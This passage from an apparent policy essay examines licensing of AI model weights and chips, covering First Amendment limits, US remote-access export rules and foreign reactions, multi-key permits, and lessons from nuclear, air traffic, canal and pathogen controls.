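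The government could argue that model weights are closer to a machine part than to source code, which programmers write for other people to read as well as for machines to run. Nobody can read a trillion weights, and a training process sets their values. A developer could reply that researchers learn from published weights, and that its choices about training data and the model's behaviour resemble an editor's. A developer has a stronger case when it publishes weights for everyone than when it sells a closed copy to one bank.

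In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. These protections would also help supporters of licensing, because a system without them could collapse in the middle of a dispute over a dangerous model if a court decided that weights were speech.

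The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in 1965, when it struck down a Maryland law that banned showing films without a censor's approval. It held that a censor must grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and that the censor must carry the burden of proof and the judge must rule promptly. In other licensing cases the Court has required definite standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike.

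For a developer that wants to publish a model, a licensing office would have to:

- publish its criteria in advance, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help;
- decide by a deadline;
- give reasons that address the model's test results;
- defend a refusal before a court that can overturn it.

The deadline for a decision is the hardest part to design. If silence counts as refusal, the office can block a model by ignoring the application. Treating silence as approval means an overworked office may allow the release of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall the weights afterward. Requiring the office to ask a judge for more time avoids both problems, although each request would take up time the testers need for testing.

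Published criteria and reasons could also help attackers by revealing what a model can do. A judge can read the sensitive parts in private, but the public then has to trust the judge. The voluntary American framework for reviewing models before release doesn't meet even the first of these conditions, because its terms remain unpublished.

### Objections from countries that host data centres

An American agency can decide whether the operator in Norway and its Chinese customer may do business, even though both are outside the United States. Foreign companies and governments had no vote on the November rule. They can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

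Most host governments have chosen to cooperate. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the United States check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said Singapore tracks how its data centres use these chips. In return, Singapore wants "trusted access" for its own companies.

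Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "we will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Compliance could be expensive. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculates that in its worst case the restrictions could cut economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

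Malaysia also lacks the information it would need to help. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia is partly responsible for this gap, since it requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their users.

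The exemption for American companies causes a different kind of resentment. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says the rule affects telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. It will have less effect on those that rent from an American cloud provider. A government that wants its own computing infrastructure therefore has to ask the US government for permission or depend on a company subject to US jurisdiction. Allies noticed this risk earlier. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission as saying that President Biden's 2023 order on AI would "contribute to reinforcing American dominance".

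China has objected much more strongly. Its foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. "Long-arm jurisdiction" describes the rule fairly well, but Beijing's own draft would also reach abroad, by requiring permission to install a Chinese model in a foreign bank.

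The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. It also cites a forecast, made before the rule, that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Control over that much of a rival's supply is valuable in negotiations. But if Washington traded the rule away for minerals, host countries that had turned away Chinese customers would have lost business over a rule that Washington used as leverage.

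### Ways to limit the power

Engineers can divide the power to refuse by requiring several parties to sign each permit. Suppose five organisations hold keys for chips that stop working without a monthly permit. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to issue a permit improperly but easier to withhold one improperly. The last column assumes each keyholder independently misses 5 per cent of deadlines.

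| Signatures needed | Keyholders who can approve a dangerous run by colluding | Keyholders who can block a harmless run by refusing | Permits that arrive late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | Almost none |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | About 23% |

Requiring all five signatures gives every keyholder a veto, which protects well against reckless approval but not against coercion. An honest data centre would also face a late permit nearly three times a year. Requiring three signatures is a better compromise if the five keyholders are independent, which five agencies that answer to the same president are not. Ansari knew of no prototype of such a system.

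Narrow triggers limit the reasons for refusing access. If an authority may act only on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, it can't use a licence to punish a small newspaper that operates a chatbot. Decisions are also faster because officials have less to consider. But officials can't act on a danger that lawmakers didn't foresee until the law changes.

The same principle applies to what an authority collects. Bernabei and colleagues would let software on the chip record whether a run passed a compute threshold, or take snapshots of the weights, but not collect the training data. The threshold check collects little, but a government that stored the snapshots would hold copies of the models everyone else was trying to guard. Once a mechanism exists, officials may also want to use it for other purposes. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help to get into a suspected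 terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the court hearing, so whether Apple could be forced to help remained an open legal question.

An expiry date makes legislators decide again whether an authority still needs its powers. It adds no delay to individual decisions, but a rival can wait for the powers to lapse, and a divided legislature may let them lapse by accident. Expiry would have helped with the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. Individual refusals could expire too, so a company BIS refused one year would get a new decision the next.

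A public register of decisions would make favouritism easier to see. If American companies usually waited 20 days for a licence and Malaysian ones waited 200, reporters and courts could ask why. Keeping the register would take officials little time, but entries listing the buyer, quantity and address would also show competitors and thieves where the chips are. Publishing the details six months late would reduce that risk, though by then a refused start-up might have run out of money. BIS's new power to notify companies individually that they need a licence makes favouritism harder to see, because the notices don't have to be public.

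Of these safeguards, only independent review can reverse a wrongful refusal. Appeals against BIS decisions currently go to the head of BIS. An outside tribunal would be more credible, particularly to a foreign applicant, if its members could see classified evidence and didn't depend on BIS for their jobs.

Reviewing every decision before it takes effect would be slow. If 10,000 chips sat idle during a review, each week of waiting would waste 1.68 million chip-hours, and a dangerous run could continue while the tribunal considered whether to stop it. To avoid this, the law could let officials order an emergency stop that expires after a few days unless the tribunal extends it. An official acting in bad faith could still do some damage in that time, and could order another stop the following week unless the law required new evidence.

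## What nuclear, air traffic, shipping and pathogen controls show

People who design controls for AI often borrow from the systems that govern nuclear material, air traffic, shipping and pathogens, which have long records of success and failure. An air traffic controller can keep a full aircraft on the ground for an hour without giving the airline a hearing, and airlines accept this. Officials have also spent decades accounting for plutonium, putting pilots on ships and approving transfers of anthrax.

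### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with operators' records, count fuel assemblies and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container but don't prevent it.

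Inspectors check whether a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is missing. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. How quickly inspectors need to notice depends on the conversion time, which is how long a country with everything else ready would take to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts. The last column below comes from an earlier edition of the IAEA glossary and applies to countries that the agency has not cleared of having undeclared material.

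| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting missing nuclear material should roughly match the time needed to turn it into bomb parts. But a well-prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts nearly three weeks before the deadline for detecting that the metal was missing.

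Some plants also handle plutonium as liquid or powder, which nobody can measure exactly. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A country could hide a series of small thefts in that margin. The IAEA's glossary also lists cruder methods, such as borrowing material from another site during an inspection or replacing fuel assemblies with dummies. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used similar methods with servers.

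Governments are separately responsible for guarding nuclear material in transit. An international convention requires escorts to keep constant watch over any international shipment of 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium, and to stay in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack. IAEA inspectors needn't travel with the shipment, because they can seal the container before it leaves and check the seal when it arrives.

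The worst failure came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared material. The agency then began looking for what countries had left out of their declarations, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It still can't enter a site without the country's consent. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. In 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation. Inspectors could no longer verify about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities.

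Nuclear checks are also lightest in the countries with the most to check. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the agency's conclusions covered only selected facilities. An AI agreement on those terms would leave out most of what it was meant to cover, because the United States and China train the most powerful models.

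### A significant quantity of chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately with a low-tech version of nuclear safeguards, if they had access to the data centres. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to check that none were removed.

They wouldn't have to test every chip. Under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the counterpart of 8 kg of plutonium might be 325 H100s, enough to reach the ceiling in 90 days. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 H100s but has replaced 325 of them with dummies. A standard sampling formula gives the number to test:

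chips to test ≈ *N* × (1 − *m*^(1/*d*))

*N* is the number of declared chips, *d* the number of dummies, and *m* the chance of missing them all. For a 5 per cent chance of missing them:

10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/325)) ≈ 92

Testing 92 chips at random would be a morning's work, provided that the test reliably recognises a dummy.

Unlike the 8 kg figure, the 325-chip figure would soon be out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, 12 chips could do the work of 325 after three years. To find 12 dummies among 10,000 chips with the same confidence, the inspector would have to test about 2,200.

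The time available for detection also depends on how many chips the cheat has. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 90 days on 325 H100s but only nine on 3,250. Monthly inspections would probably catch the first run before it finished but could miss the second, so inspectors would need to visit large clusters much more often or stay on site.

### Directing aircraft

Before an airline flight, the operator files a plan with the route, altitude and speed. In Europe, Eurocontrol's central office compares these plans with the number of aircraft that controllers can handle in each block of airspace. If a block can take 40 aircraft an hour and 50 are due to enter, the office gives some of them later take-off times. A delayed flight must take off between five minutes before its slot and ten minutes after it. The office shares out the airspace mainly in the order in which flights were due to enter it,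 and doesn't judge whether a trip is worthwhile.

A controller also has to clear each flight. The pilot reads the clearance back so that either of them can catch a mistake. Controllers then track the aircraft in flight and can tell the pilot to change direction, height or speed at any time. US rules forbid pilots to deviate from a clearance except in an emergency or when the aircraft's own collision-warning system requires it. Small planes, however, can fly by sight through much of the sky without a clearance, much as the draft AI treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

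In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. One controller was covering two workstations and noticed the danger late. He told a Russian airliner to descend while its collision-warning system was instructing the crew to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, but the other aircraft, a cargo plane, was also descending, as its own warning system had instructed. The rules had not made it clear enough which instruction took priority. A data centre with a human supervisor and chips that enforce permits could have the same problem if the supervisor approved a run that the chips blocked, or rejected one that they allowed.

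Air traffic control has also failed by stopping more than it needed to. In August 2023 a single flight plan that British software couldn't interpret shut down both the main planning system and its backup. Controllers kept airborne aircraft apart, but staff had to process new plans by hand, which disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers. Offline licensing would expose data centres to the same kind of breakdown.

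### Pilots and bookings in canals

The Suez Canal Authority sends ships through in convoys and requires each large ship to take a pilot. The Panama Canal takes bookings and normally handles about 36 ships a day. Each passage uses fresh water from a lake, so a drought forced the canal to cut this to 22 in December 2023. In November, one company had paid nearly $4 million at auction to avoid the queue. Auctions give scarce capacity to the highest bidder. If a compute authority ran one, the largest AI companies would probably win most of the slots, whether or not their work was the safest.

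A pilot in the Panama Canal takes control of the ship's movements, while a pilot in the Suez Canal advises the ship's master, who remains in command and responsible for any damage.

On 23 March 2021 the Ever Given, a container ship 400 metres long, ran aground in the Suez Canal in strong winds with two of the canal's pilots on board. It blocked the canal for six days while more than 400 ships waited. The pilots knew the canal, but a huge ship in a narrow channel can't simply stop, because it loses the ability to steer as it slows. The best chance to prevent the accident was to keep the ship out of the canal until the wind dropped. The canal authority, which could have done this, also earns a toll from every passage, much as a cloud provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to check.

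A training run is easier to stop than a ship because developers regularly save their progress. Transferring a finished model is more like moving a ship through a channel, because the supervisor has little time to act once it starts.

A ship that the Suez Canal Authority refuses can still sail around Africa, which adds a week or more to the trip. The authority's power over shipowners is limited by the cost of that detour. Cloud providers' power over customers is similarly limited when a customer they turn away can rent compute elsewhere.

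### Approving each pathogen transfer

Of the four regimes, American pathogen controls most resemble licensing model transfers, because whoever receives a pathogen can multiply it. The official figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which the US health and agriculture departments run together. The program covers organisms and toxins such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin.

A laboratory must first register, naming the pathogens it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms they will use and the work they will do. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate. In 2024 they approved seven new laboratories, one of which had applied in 2019. At the end of that year, 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered.

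The FBI also checks the records of everyone who will have access, and the clearance lasts three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people were cleared. The checks ruled out 18 people that year, mostly because of their immigration status or criminal convictions. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded.

Even registered laboratories need permission for each transfer between them. According to older instructions from the CDC, the federal disease-control agency, a decision typically takes 48 hours. Under the 2006 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a permit lasted 30 days and became void at once if any fact behind it changed. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. Laboratories cancelled 47 of these and had not shipped another three by the end of the year. They completed 188 transfers that year, including seven that officials had approved in 2023.

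A cleared person packs a sample of a pathogen such as anthrax, and the sender records who packed it, how many packages there are, when they leave and who at the receiving end has been notified, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 2 Guidance Document*. The parcel can then go by ordinary courier without a guard, whereas plutonium travels under guard. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that nothing on the outside identifies the contents, so the package is "lost in the crowd". The recipient has two business days to confirm arrival, according to the current rule on eCFR, the government's regulations website. The 2006 text also required the recipient to report a parcel that was 48 hours late.

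The programme's reported results are good. In 2024 it received no reports of theft and nine of losses. The laboratory recovered the missing material in one case, and the other eight were due to poor record-keeping. The programme also received 273 reports of accidental releases, none of which made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of them. Some of these laboratories were handling patients' samples before anyone knew what the samples contained.

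Officials suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. They inspect laboratories often and expect them to fix any problems found. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report.

Pathogen controls failed for 12 years at an Army laboratory without a break-in. From 2004 to 2015, the laboratory, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Staff believed they had killed the bacteria with radiation, and shipping dead anthrax doesn't require the same permission as shipping live anthrax. The U.S. Army (2015) traced samples to all 50 states and nine foreign countries. A Pentagon review reported by U.S. Forces Korea found live bacteria in 17 of the first 33 batches it tested.

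The Army could not identify a single cause. GAO later found that the government had no common standard for making sure a pathogen was dead before shipping it and no firm requirement to report mistakes, according to the Center for Public Integrity. GAO knew of 21 improper shipments across the system, but there may have been more.

### The four regimes side by side

| | Nuclear material | Air traffic | Canals | Pathogens |
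|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Kilograms and fuel assemblies | Aircraft in each block of airspace | Passages per day | Laboratories, people, pathogens and transfers |
| Who schedules | Nobody rations use | A central office | The canal authority | Nobody rations use |
| Who licenses | National regulators | National aviation authorities | The ship's flag state, then the canal | Two US departments |
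| Fixed route | A planned and guarded one | The route and height in the clearance | The canal itself | Only the two ends |
| Who escorts | Guards | A controller, by radio | A pilot on board | Nobody |
| What follows a refusal | The material stays put, but a country can expel inspectors | The aircraft waits or changes route | The ship waits or sails around | The sample stays put |
| A major failure | Iraq's undeclared programme | Conflicting orders over Überlingen | The Ever Given, with pilots aboard | Live anthrax that staff thought was dead |

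### Sending a model under pathogen rules

Suppose a developer in California wants to send the weights of a 2-terabyte model to a partner in Norway, and an authority applies the pathogen rules.

1. **Registration.** The authority inspects both data centres before either may hold the model. This would work well, and it could turn away a partner whose network has too many exits.
2. **Clearance.** Everyone able to copy the file passes a records check. These checks find convictions, not intentions. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with legitimate access to anthrax sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before prosecutors could charge him.
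3. **Approval.** The permit names one version of the model and one destination. It lapses after 30 days, or immediately if the partner gets a new owner.
4. **Packing.** The developer encrypts the file, records a digital fingerprint of its contents and releases the key only to the approved machines. This is much safer than an unmarked cardboard box.
5. **Receipt.** The partner confirms that the file has arrived. A missing parcel of anthrax tells both laboratories that something is wrong, but if a thief copies the weights on the way, the original still arrives on time.
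6. **Disposal.** A laboratory that leaves the pathogen programme must document that it has destroyed its stock or passed it to another registered laboratory. The Norwegian partner could delete its file and sign a statement, but it couldn't prove that no copy remained.

The authority also couldn't approve every copy of a model individually. The pathogen programme handles fewer than five transfers a week, whereas a company running a popular model may load the weights onto new machines every few minutes. The authority would have to approve the data centre and let the operator make copies inside it.

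Two other pathogen rules would be useful for models. Laboratories need advance permission for certain experiments, such as giving a dangerous organism drug resistance that it would not acquire naturally. A similar rule could require a developer's partner to get permission before retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Laboratories can also ask officials to exempt a weakened strain. The programme received one new request in 2024, for African swine fever virus, and refused it. A developer could likewise apply to export a less capable version of its model under lighter rules.

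The anthrax failure shows the risk of such exemptions. Dugway's own staff decided whether the bacteria were dead, and the transfer rules applied only if they were alive. If developers test their own models and those that pass need no licence, a bad test could let a developer send a dangerous model to hundreds of recipients while following the rules. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluating models to be at an early stage, so an authority would at least need to check how the developer had tested. Dugway could tell its recipients to destroy the remaining samples, but telling recipients to delete model weights would be less likely to help.

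### Why pilots obey

Pilots and shipowners usually benefit from obeying traffic controllers. A pilot who ignores a controller risks dying in a collision, and shipowners want their ships to get through a canal undamaged. If they are refused permission to proceed, they typically lose a few hours or days. But an AI company that ignores a limit on training may get a better model than its competitors, while other people bear much of the danger. A company that is refused permission for a long time could also lose its lead. An AI scheduler would therefore need much stronger means of enforcement than an airport does.

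The comparison with air traffic control has some value, because pilots also benefit when everyone else obeys. The AI company employees who asked for a way to slow down together described a similar interest. A company willing to delay if its rivals did too would benefit from an authority that could hold them all to it. But an AI company would have to trust inspectors to check on its rivals, whereas a pilot can see the other aircraft on a screen.

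The ease of copying model weights matters more. A thief who steals 8 kg of plutonium has enough for one bomb but needs more for a second, and the owner can discover that some is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and one person can supply copies to everyone. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, so a control system can still be worth having after a few determined countries have evaded it. With model weights, a single evasion could defeat the whole system if the weights are then published.

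Plutonium can't be used remotely, so an inspector who finds it where it should be has learned most of what matters. Similarly, a canal pilot knows which ship is in the canal. Rented chips can be used remotely, so knowing where they are doesn't show who is using them. The pathogen rules handle this better because they track people as well as places, but they cover fewer than 9,000 people, nearly all of whom have to enter a laboratory in person.

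Controls already apply to private companies, since airlines and shipping companies are mostly private and 17 per cent of the registered pathogen laboratories are commercial. Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle than private ownership. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing its secrets. He suggests limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips, to check whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring features. That would protect the developer's methods, but inspectors would learn little about what it was training.

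### An atomic agency or an aviation agency?

Belfield argues for an AI counterpart to the IAEA by comparing training a model to enriching uranium. Both need rare, expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, so governments can find and monitor the places where they happen. He thinks chips may even be easier to control. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

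Belfield answers three criticisms of the idea. One is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but don't agree about AI. He sees considerable agreement that advanced AI could threaten national security, but accepts that scientists have not reached a consensus. He expects tests of new models to supply the evidence. Testing is a slower way to reach agreement than the IAEA's founders had, since they met after Hiroshima.

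Critics also object that software is intangible. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment. He is right about training, but a developer has to train a model only once, whereas a country has to enrich more uranium for every bomb. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls before and during a training run, but not afterwards.

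Belfield says most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and watching for violations, contrary to the remaining charge that it has failed. Iraq and North Korea are serious exceptions. Fear of retaliation, alliances and expense also kept many countries from building bombs, so it is hard to say how much credit inspectors deserve.

The time it takes to set up inspections may be the bigger problem. The IAEA dates from 1957, and Belfield notes that its model agreement on inspections took another 13 years. If compute needs fell threefold a year for 13 years, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^19, or two days on one H100. Nobody knows whether progress will last that long, but an AI agency would have to develop much faster than the IAEA did. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms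 improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

The main rival proposal, which Belfield attributes to Robert Trager and colleagues, is modelled on the international aviation and shipping organisations. An international body would certify that a country regulates AI properly, and the country would inspect its own companies. Belfield's proposed agency would inspect companies and data centres directly, though he considers the difference one of degree. Certifying countries requires fewer foreign inspectors and exposes fewer secrets, but it relies on a government to be strict with companies it may badly want to succeed.

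Belfield points out that the aviation and shipping bodies have no counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the nuclear exports that countries without safeguards can receive. Aviation has a milder sanction. If the United States finds that a country's safety oversight falls below international standards, that country's airlines can't add new American routes. Belfield's plan to let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips would work similarly, as long as the certified countries control the chip supply.

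### What carries over to chips and weights

Nuclear accounting methods suit chips well. Officials can register each chip, require notice when it changes hands, test random samples, and use cameras and seals between visits. Guards can protect shipments. Nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, which makes those factories a chokepoint, like a canal in shipping. Air traffic control's booked slots and controllers with the power to intervene would also suit large clusters, where a training run has a start date and lasts for weeks. Inspectors would also need customer checks.

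The useful precedents for controlling model weights come almost entirely from pathogen controls: registered recipients, cleared staff, permits that expire and advance approval for dangerous changes. These measures work when the developer and its partner intend to comply. Methods that rely on noticing that something is missing, such as stocktaking and reports of late parcels, don't work for weights.

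Chips and weights have no threshold as stable as the 8 kg used for plutonium, and regulators can't count on the kind of self-interest that leads pilots to keep their aircraft apart.
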